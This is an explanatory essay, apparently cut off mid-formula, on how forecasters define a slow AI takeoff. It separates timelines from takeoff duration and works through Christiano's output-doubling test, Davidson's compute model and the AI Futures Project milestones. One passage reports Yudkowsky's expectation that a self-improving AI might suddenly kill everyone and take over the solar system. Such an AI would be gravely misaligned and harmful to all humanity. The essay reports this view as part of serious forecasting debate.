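# What counts as a slow AI takeoff, and why slow does not mean far away

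## What takeoff and timelines mean

An AI takeoff is AI's transition from a small source of influence on the world to an overwhelming one, as Daniel Kokotajlo described it for the forecasting project AI Impacts. People who study the future of AI disagree about how fast this transition will be, and usually state their positions as "slow takeoff" or "fast takeoff". They also disagree about *timelines*, the calendar dates by which they expect particular AI milestones.

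A forecaster who says "slow takeoff" may mean that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is decades away. Another may mean that the world economy will be doubling every few years before superintelligence arrives, and may expect those doublings to start soon. This second claim is about the order of events rather than their date, so it can be true whether they happen in the 2030s or the 2090s.

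### Date, duration and shape

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Suppose it arrives in year H, and superintelligence follows D years later. Superintelligence then arrives in year H + D. H is a date and D is a duration, and nothing in the sum ties one to the other. Two dates and two durations give four combinations, all of them coherent:

| | Takeoff lasts 1 year | Takeoff lasts 20 years |
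|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI in 2028 | Superintelligence in 2029 | Superintelligence in 2048 |
| Human-level AI in 2060 | Superintelligence in 2061 | Superintelligence in 2080 |

The twenty-year takeoff that begins in 2028 ends in 2048, thirteen years before the end of the one-year takeoff that begins in 2060. Someone who takes "slow" to mean "later" would get their order wrong.

What a slower takeoff implies about timelines also depends on which date people hold fixed. If two people agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, the one who expects a slower takeoff expects superintelligence later. If they agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2050, a twenty-year takeoff has to begin in 2030 and a one-year takeoff in 2049, so the person who expects the slower takeoff expects human-level AI nineteen years sooner. In practice, the date and length of a takeoff may still affect each other,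 because both depend on computing power, money and AI systems that help with research.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same four boxes in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first such system to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Many at the company, he wrote, thought the safest box was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". That preference makes sense only if a takeoff can be both near and slow.

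Takeoffs also differ in shape, meaning how progress is spread between the start and the end. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 0 when human-level AI arrives and at 100 when superintelligence does. In a takeoff that runs from 2028 to 2048, the index might rise by five points every year. It might also creep up to 3 over more than nineteen years, then gain the other 97 points in the last few months. Both versions have the same dates and duration, but people live with strong intermediate systems for most of two decades in the gradual version and see hardly any in the sudden one.

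A short takeoff can be gradual too. An index that climbs about two points a week covers its whole range in a year without a jump. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to the face of Everest, which is continuous, with no point much higher than the points a millimetre away, but still very steep. The pace can also change during a takeoff. OpenAI expected that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages.

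### Milestones and measures

A date or a duration means little until the speaker says which milestones it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers conducted in 2023. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These milestones sound much alike, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. Forecasters using several methods have since moved their dates nearer, so neither year is a good guide to current opinion.

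Estimates of how long takeoff will last also measure different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. He predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from a system that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate as 1.5 years if the leading developer works at full speed and without regulation.

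Even careful readers get this wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's model as measuring the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, but his main measure ends at roughly human-level AI.

Davidson also separates how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow, and argues that either can grow faster than the other. Capabilities might increase rapidly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy for decades. Or businesses might adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, so that the effects occur over a shorter period than the capability gains did. He thinks the effects probably matter more and are harder to forecast.

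The usual measure of AI's effects is world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its doubling time is the number of years it would take to double at its current growth rate. If output grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so at the recent rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in a little over 23 years.

Most people in this debate expect the pace of AI progress to depend mainly on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every step. It could speed up progress by creating a loop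 in which AI systems help build more capable systems, which then make further improvements. Chan and colleagues note that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workflows could weaken the loop, but they find at least some speed-up plausible.

### How the words acquired several meanings

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued mainly about that loop in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly, and it came to mean much the same as "hard takeoff".

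Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be an exception.

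Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what was special about AI. He gave the most weight to recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* illustrates the idea with two equations. Constant effort yields steady gains, y = mt, like a bond whose owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests the interest, the rate of gain depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so growth is exponential, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking creates a similar but longer feedback loop. Yudkowsky argued that this loop should either peter out or explode, because a soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

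One reader objected that m can take any value and that the equation contains no line between fast and slow. The objection is right about the equation, because with m unknown, the exponential could double in an hour or in a decade. Yudkowsky's claim in the comments was looser and easier to defend. He said that the range of speeds humans could keep pace with is narrow, and that a self-improving AI's speed would probably fall above or below it.

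The label "slow" fits Hanson badly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity*, notes that he and Yudkowsky both expected very fast change eventually. Hanson expected AI to begin as software copies of human brains, and he thought an economy of such machines might double within months. But he denied that one project would race ahead of everyone else. When he listed the conditions that let a single competitor dominate, Yudkowsky remarked that he should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

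The philosopher Nick Bostrom moved the discussion to clock time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates when human-level machine intelligence will arrive from how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, as the table above does. He classed takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast, with slow meaning decades or centuries. Some readers accepted his two milestones but disliked using clock time to measure the gap between them. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 post, proposed measuring it by how much useful safety work people could do in that period, since a few days might be enough if AI had made researchers vastly more productive.

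By then the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had given the words another sense. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a breakthrough within a small group fast and a continuous acceleration spread across the economy slow. To make the contrast testable, he stated it in terms of how quickly world output doubles. A takeoff can be slow in this sense without superintelligence being decades away or arriving decades after human-level AI. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says Christiano inherited Hanson's side of the argument but still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

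In 2020 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, gathered the definitions then in circulation, because people who argued about takeoff kept turning out to mean different things by it. He found about a dozen. Besides those of Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Christiano, his catalogue has:

- continuous takeoff, in which AI develops roughly as past progress would lead one to expect;
- a measure of how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a growing share of the world's economic activity;
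- Eric Drexler's picture of many specialised AI services, with no single system that does everything first;
- "no takeoff", for the view that economic growth never speeds up very much, even if someone builds superintelligent machines.

### Who leads, and the tests that remain

Several entries in the catalogue concern who leads. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff happens inside one project, Hanson's growth happens across a whole economy, and Drexler's services come from many developers. Other writers make this distinction with the terms local and global, individual and collective, or unipolar and multipolar. It matters a great deal for the distribution of power, but it doesn't determine how fast takeoff is, so it can be set aside in deciding what counts as slow. One laboratory could pull steadily ahead of the rest over fifteen years, or thirty could go from human-level AI to superintelligence together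 in six months.

There are three tests for a slow takeoff, and a takeoff in any decade could pass or fail each of them. A takeoff is slow under Christiano's economic test if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is slow under the duration test if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes years or longer, though Bostrom reserved the word for decades or centuries. It is slow under the continuity test if progress on a stated measure stays close to its past trend, however steep that trend may be.

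## The economic test of a slow takeoff

Christiano's economic test requires world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. It also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. In general, output should double over some period of 4n years before it first doubles over n years.

An interval can begin on any day, so it doesn't have to match calendar years. When output doubles in n years at a steady pace, it grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year. This converts doubling times into the growth rates that economists usually report:

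| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| About 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists estimates of how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975, an average growth rate of 4.7% a year. To meet the four-year clause, the world economy would have to grow about four times as fast for four years. That is "slow" only compared with output doubling in a single year.

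### When the four years must end

For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay critical of this criterion, interprets it the same way. If the two doublings could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow.

The test can give different results depending on whether the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts or only before it ends. Suppose an economy grows 3% a year for decades and then doubles in one year. A little over ten months into that last year, output is already twice what it was four years earlier, because the ordinary years supply the rest of the growth. On the looser reading, this very abrupt takeoff therefore counts as slow. On the stricter reading, the four years must end by the time the fast year starts. Output grows only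 12.6% over those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

### Why the eight-year clause matters

A sudden burst of growth can pass the four-year clause. Suppose output grows 3% a year for three years and 83.03% in the fourth. Since 1.03³ × 1.8303 is just over 2, output has doubled over the four years without doubling in any single year. If it then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff passes the clause, even though growth jumped from 3% to 83% from one year to the next.

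The same path fails the eight-year clause. Its first two-year doubling begins about eleven months before the 83% year, and until then output has grown at only 3% a year. At that rate, output rises by only 27% in eight years. The path would still fail if growth in the fifth year were just 10%, because that growth and the 83% before it would together double output in two years.

Other paths pass the eight-year clause but fail the four-year one. If output grows 9.1% a year for ten years and then doubles in a single year, an eight-year doubling is complete before the first two-year doubling begins. But output rises only 41% in the four years before the jump, short of the doubling that the four-year clause requires.

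The test is harder to pass than it looks because it requires both clauses. Suppose growth rises from 3% to 18.9% and stays there for exactly four years, and output then doubles in the next year. This path just satisfies the four-year clause. But the first two-year doubling begins sixteen months before the four years are up, and output has grown by only 86% over the eight years before that, so the path narrowly fails the second clause. People who quote the criterion often leave out that clause, so readers may need to check which version they mean.

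### If output never doubles in a year

Christiano's criterion compares when world output first doubles within four years with when it first doubles within one year, but the one-year doubling might never happen. World output could keep growing at about 3% a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, finds no decisive evidence of a takeoff so far. Or growth could rise to 30% a year and stay there. Output would then double every 2.6 years, which would transform the world, but it would never double within one year. Calling that a slow takeoff seems natural, though the criterion was not written for this case.

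A catastrophe could also end the record of world output. In an online exchange transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's summary of the fast view, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone. If world output counts as doubling when an AI converts the solar system to its own purposes over a few days, this takeoff is fast, and Yudkowsky was happy to argue for that result. If output means goods and services for people, it never doubles within a year.

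A forecast therefore needs three probabilities: one for passing the test, one for failing it and one for no one-year doubling. Forecasts that combine them are hard to interpret. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 220 people have answered *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), and together they put the chance of passing the four-year clause at 57%. On a separate question, the site's forecasters gave a 43% chance that world output will double over a four-year interval before 2050.

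Every takeoff that passes the four-year clause contains a four-year doubling, so the first probability can't be higher than the second over the same period. The two groups may disagree. More likely, many of those answering the first question ignored the futures in which growth never becomes that fast, and estimated only which doubling would come first if both happened. A third question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), covers the second clause. Its 45 forecasters put the chance at 61%.

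### Growth that keeps accelerating

Christiano did not tie his criterion to a formula, but a simple family of curves shows what it picks out. Let world output in year t be

Y = C / (T − t)^a

where C sets the size of the economy and a sets the shape of the curve. T is the year in which the formula would give infinite output. No real economy could get there, so the curve can only describe the approach. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

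Consider an interval of n years that begins with s years left before T. Output doubles over it when

(s / (s − n))^a = 2.

Solving for s gives s = nk / (k − 1), where k = 2^(1/a). The first n-year doubling therefore begins with nk / (k − 1) years left and ends n years later, with n / (k − 1) years left.

The four-year doubling ends with 4 / (k − 1) years left, and the one-year doubling begins with k / (k − 1) years left. The first of these moments comes no later than the second exactly when k is 4 or less. Since k = 2^(1/a), that means a must be at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2, one doubling ends at the instant the other begins, and this counts as a pass here.)

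The number k is also the factor by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. A takeoff on one of these curves passes if every doubling takes at least a quarter as long as its predecessor:

| a | Each doubling, compared with the last | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling begins | Four-year clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% as long | 9.7 years before T | 3.4 years before T | Passes |
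| 1 | 50% as long | 4 years before T | 2 years before T | Passes |
| 1/2 | 25% as long | 1.3 years before T | 1.3 years before T | Just passes |
| 1/3 | 12.5% as long | 0.6 years before T | 1.1 years before T | Fails |

Replacing four and one with eight and two doubles both sides of the comparison and leaves the condition unchanged, so the two clauses always give the same result on these curves. Their results differ only when growth changes pace less regularly, as in the examples above.

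The condition doesn't include C or T, so it gives no information about when a takeoff will happen. With a equal to 1 and T in 2050, the four-year doubling runs from 2042 to 2046 and the one-year doubling from 2048 to 2049. If T is 2100 instead, every date moves fifty years later, but the result stays the same.

Christiano's own sketch of the future in *Hyperbolic growth* has the same property. After a doubling that ends in 2025, the next five take ten years, five years, two years, one year and six months, so the one-year doubling ends in 2043. This sequence passes both clauses. Christiano wrote that he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, but it would pass with any of these start dates.

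Such a curve does give a date if we assume the world is already on it. Growth at any moment is a / (T − t), so growth of 3% a year would put T about 34 years away if a is 1, and about 17 years away if a is 1/2. The more gradual curve would therefore reach its end later. But the assumption is doubtful, because output has not been accelerating in recent decades. In Christiano's list, the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 was followed by a 20-year doubling and then an even slower one.

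AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that, over long periods, growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. On the curves above, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1/a), so that pattern corresponds to a = 1, well on the slow side of the line. If the pattern resumed, the resulting takeoff would pass the economic test for a slow takeoff.

People disagree about whether growth will accelerate again. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that a standard model of accelerating growth may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data. He also thought the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* suggested that the highest growth rates might already be in the past. By the reader's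 figures, annual growth was around 6% in 1965 but about 3.5% after the economy had doubled three more times, whereas three doublings had previously always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. Christiano acknowledged that extending the hyperbolic curve was speculative, but thought it was more speculative to extend forty years of slowing growth indefinitely.

### Which past doublings failed

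Kokotajlo applied the general rule to the past in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). For each date in a series of world output estimates, he worked out how long output had taken to double. He then looked for a doubling that had finished before that one began and had taken no more than four times as long.

Two periods failed the test. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, but it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Output also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. This earlier period roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture, in about 9,000 BC.

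The Industrial Revolution passed the test, and so did the recovery after 1300, though less clearly. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The recovery still satisfied the rule because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, before it fell.

The data for the two failures are weak. Nobody measured world output in 4,000 BC, and the estimates come mostly from a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong assembled in 1998. For the older case, Kokotajlo had so few figures that he had to extrapolate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace. He called the failure likely but not certain. Christiano's list of doublings and the AI Impacts work on growth trends also rely on DeLong's estimates, so their agreement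 about the broad shape of history is not independent confirmation.

Christiano originally meant the four-to-one ratio to be more abrupt than any plausible precedent. He accepted that the farming-era figures contradicted this, though he was sceptical of them and suspected that later revisions would smooth them out. Even if the figures are right, they offer only modest support for expecting a fast takeoff from AI, since they show at most two failures of the test and none in the last 5,000 years.

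The test has little to do with how many years a takeoff lasts. The doubling between 4,000 and 3,000 BC took a thousand years, but it counts as a "fast" takeoff because growth before it had been even slower. Similarly, an economy whose quickest doubling so far took 15 years breaks the general rule if it goes straight to a doubling of less than three years and nine months.

### Adding AI output to human output

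A smooth growth curve for the whole economy doesn't show how AI would produce the growth. A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part might grow steadily for years while remaining too small to affect the total. By the time it visibly affected world output, it would be close to overtaking the rest of the economy. The post concludes that a takeoff could be slow in technological terms and still fail the economic test.

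A reply evidently written by Christiano, since its writer refers to the criterion and the original odds as their own, works through the arithmetic of this picture. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from about 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which is enough to double the total. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, and the reply puts the dividing line between slow and fast at roughly a tripling each year.

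Adding 3% annual growth in human output makes the line more exact. Let AI output be r times human output, and let it grow by a factor of g each year. Total output doubles over the next year when

(1.03 + gr) / (1 + r) = 2, or r = 0.97 / (g − 2).

If AI output triples each year (g = 3), the one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.97 times human output (r = 0.97). Taking human output at that point as 1, human output four years earlier was 0.888 and AI output was 0.97 / 81, or 0.012. Total output therefore more than doubled over those four years, from 0.900 to 1.97. If AI output quadruples each year (g = 4), the one-year doubling starts much sooner, when AI output is only 0.485 times human output. Total output grew from 0.890 to 1.485 over the previous four years, which is less than a doubling.

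| AI output each year | AI output compared with human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the preceding four years | Growth in total output over the eight years before the first two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times | 194% | 213% | 55% |
| Triples | 97% | 119% | 44% |
| Quadruples | 49% | 67% | 35% |
| Grows sixfold | 24% | 40% | 30% |

A takeoff passes the four-year clause if the third column shows at least 100%, and the dividing line is AI output growth of about 3.2-fold a year. The last column is a bigger problem for the slow view, because even AI output that grows 2.5-fold a year fails the eight-year clause by a wide margin. No constant growth rate in this model leads to a one-year doubling and passes both clauses. If AI output only doubles each year, total output can approach a one-year doubling but never reach it, because the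 rest of the economy grows only 3%. A commenter in the same exchange missed this and sketched a future in which AI output doubles annually and total output doubles during 2033.

To pass both clauses, AI output has to grow more slowly while its share of the economy is rising than it does afterwards. For example, it would pass if it grew 50% a year until it was twice human output, then tripled every year.

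Christiano did not think real economies would behave like the simple sum. When the reply was written, AI's output seemed to be growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean failing the test. But the reply lists several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than that:

- People and AI systems make each other more productive, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI then raises total output earlier. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this, in which AI handles short tasks and people handle long ones, would be enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow.
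- Computers and large experiments are major inputs to AI research, and their supply can't grow as quickly as the supply of AI labour.
- Part of AI's growth came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes hard to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other considerations suggest a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on AI R&D, while most people do other jobs. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it matches the output of billions. The benefit of adding more AI systems might also grow as the systems improve.

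Commenters disagreed most clearly about the first point in the list. One thought that people and AI would raise each other's productivity by a negligible amount, but said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI systems would earn before AI transformed the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, he said. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

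Christiano also raised his estimate of the chance that a one-year doubling would arrive without a four-year doubling before it, from about 30% at first to 40–50% in the reply. But almost all of the probability of a fast takeoff was now on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and the chance of a much more abrupt leap had fallen below 10%. He had therefore grown more confident that progress would be gradual, though someone who hears only "50% fast" could easily conclude the opposite.

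### Measuring AI's share of the economy

The two-part economy suggests that we could also measure a takeoff by AI's share of output rather than by total output. Tobias Baumann proposed this in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* because he thought "human-level AI" was a poor starting point. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He argued that by the time it matches people at every intellectual task, it will greatly surpass them at most, so the transition will be nearly over.

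Baumann would instead measure how long autonomous AI systems take to go from, say, 10% of world economic activity to 90%. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% shows whether the change is speeding up. Ordinary software and automation don't count. If something prevents people from deploying capable AI, he suggests measuring the share it could take over if they did.

In the two-part economy, AI's share rises from 10% to 90% when AI output goes from one-ninth of human output to nine times as much, an 81-fold increase in the ratio. If human output grows 3% a year, this takes 4.1 years when AI output triples every year and 3.2 years when it quadruples. Only the first takeoff meets Christiano's four-year clause, although the two differ by less than a year. In both cases, AI's share takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, so Baumann's comparison shows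 no acceleration.

Baumann also separates clock time from what he calls economic time, which measures how much the economy grows. He counts each doubling of world output as about 20 years, roughly how long a doubling takes at recent growth rates. If AI output triples each year, total output grows about tenfold while AI's share rises from 10% to 90%. That is a little over three doublings, or around 67 years of economic time in just over four years of clock time. Baumann thought it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in clock time and much slower in economic time.

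Like the economic test, Baumann's measure has the advantage of applying equally to a single powerful system and to many systems spread across the economy. But a reader of the version on his website, *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, pointed out that machines might take over 90% of today's economic activity without anything like human-level general intelligence, since specialised systems could do driving, factory work and shop work. AI's share would then pass 90% before the systems that most people in the takeoff debate worry about had appeared.

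## Time from human-level to superhuman AI

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes, hours or days. Neither world output nor AI's share of it shows how long this step will take.

A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's standard, but other writers would call it slow. Ajeya Cotra, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), uses "slow" for a takeoff that leaves the world unrecognisable within a few years of AI automating science. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), describes takeoffs of under a year as fast, although Bostrom would call a nine-month takeoff moderate. Most of the durations forecasters now debate fall within Bostrom's moderate range, so giving a number of years is more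 informative than using his labels.

### Davidson's gap and the speed of crossing it

Davidson's 2023 model mostly covers the earlier period between when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks and when it can do all of them, so it ends roughly where Bostrom's interval begins. A task counts once AI could take it over, even if no business uses AI for it.

The model assumes that AI's abilities depend on *effective compute*, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. If full automation requires G factors of ten more effective compute than 20% automation, and effective compute grows by S factors of ten a year, the takeoff lasts G / S years.

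Davidson's talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* breaks the speed into three parts, in factors of ten a year:

| Source of growth | Past decade | While AI crosses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Spending grows more slowly as AI moves from human-level to superhuman because developers approach the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply. Computing and algorithms improve about twice as fast because AI does part of the research. Together they raise effective compute about twentyfold each year.

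Davidson's central estimate of the gap was 3.5 factors of ten, which takes a little under three years to cross at this speed. In his aggressive case, the gap is one factor of ten and the speed is two factors of ten a year, so the takeoff lasts six months. In his conservative case, the gap is eight factors of ten and the speed is half a factor of ten a year, so it lasts sixteen years. The gap differs eightfold between these two cases and the speed only fourfold, so uncertainty about the gap matters more.

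One argument for a small gap is based on comparing human and chimpanzee brains. Humans have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and Davidson thought that chimpanzees might be unable to do even 20% of human cognitive tasks, however well evolution had prepared them. Making an AI model three times larger and training it on three times as much data takes about ten times the computation, so a tenfold increase might be enough to cross the gap.

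Automating a fifth of a job is also hard, because the job's tasks depend on one another. Businesses usually take decades to reorganise work around partial automation, and they wouldn't have that long in a short takeoff. An AI that could take over a fifth of a job without much reorganisation might be nearly good enough to do all of it.

The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are uneven. AI does better at tasks where data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. Davidson noted that language models looked likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and work in the economy is more varied than those benchmarks. He also suggested that we may already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, using methods that brought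 us nowhere near automating the rest.

The speed of the transition depends heavily on how much AI helps with its own development. Davidson's cautious guess was that AI would have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D by the time it could do 20% of those in the wider economy. That would make research about 1.3 times as fast, while automating 40% instead would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The benefit grows as AI takes on more tasks, and in Davidson's simulations AI's help shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

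He turned all this into rough personal probabilities, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI R&D | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Both rows describe the same expected future. Davidson expected AI to automate AI R&D before the wider economy, so progress would already have sped up by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. Starting the clock at 20% of AI R&D instead adds some of the slower years before that, which lowers the chance of a takeoff under three years from 50% to 30%.

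Counting backwards from full automation avoids the objection that 20% is an arbitrary place to start. In the talk's median results, world output doubles every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, which is close to its recent pace. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years when five years remain, 2.4 years when two remain and about eight months when one remains. The economy would therefore look fairly ordinary for much of the decade before AI could do every cognitive task.

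Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow within another year, unless people chose to go slower. This guess covers the interval that Bostrom's bands describe, and it is compatible with either a moderate or a fast takeoff. Davidson's main reason was that a huge amount of AI labour would become available for research. But researchers might lack the computing power to run their experiments, and new chip factories take time to build.

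Davidson's figures date from 2023. According to the AI Futures Project, computing and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and newer data bring the model's date for full automation forward from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens the time needed to cross a gap of the same size. At two factors of ten a year, a gap of 3.5 factors of ten would take 21 months to cross, compared with 32 months at Davidson's original speed. The size of the gap is harder to check, since nobody can measure it until AI has reached both ends.

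### From automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson did not design his model to forecast progress after AI had fully automated AI R&D. The AI Futures Project tried to cover that period in December 2025 with a model that includes these milestones:

- An *automated coder* can do all of a leading AI developer's programming. The developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
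- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the developer's AI R&D, with judgement as good as that of the top human researcher.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence* is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder, so it mainly determines when the takeoff begins. In the second stage, the developer can write code for experiments very quickly but has limited computing power to run them, so better coding helps less and less. Progress depends increasingly on what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The second stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste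 improves quickly.

In the third stage, AI does all the research that improves AI. The length of this stage depends partly on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research speed takes less time than the one before. Let b be the length of a doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d(1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) months,

or simply nd months if b is exactly 1. Small differences in b become important after a few rounds. If the first doubling takes four months, for example:

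| b | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 30 months | 104 months |

Two forces determine b if developers add no computing power and AI gets no better at coding. New ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort. AI's research taste also improves, so it learns more from each experiment. Doublings speed up if taste improves enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

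With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. A b of roughly 0.7 underlies *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that AI in this scenario goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

Takeoff can still be short with a value above 1, because the full model also includes growth in computing power and some further benefit from coding. In some simulations, AI goes from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades and the developer needs much more computing power to reach superintelligence.

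The evidence behind b is indirect. The group estimated how quickly research taste will improve by looking at how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

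*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the loop differently, holding computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. AI can then speed up research by becoming capable of a larger share of research tasks, or by getting more work out of each unit of computing on the tasks it already does. Efficiency gains eventually stop helping if capability doesn't also grow, because progress has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. But if capability grows without efficiency, the same computing power is spread across more tasks.

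Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the returns to efficiency and to capability are both above 1:

r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

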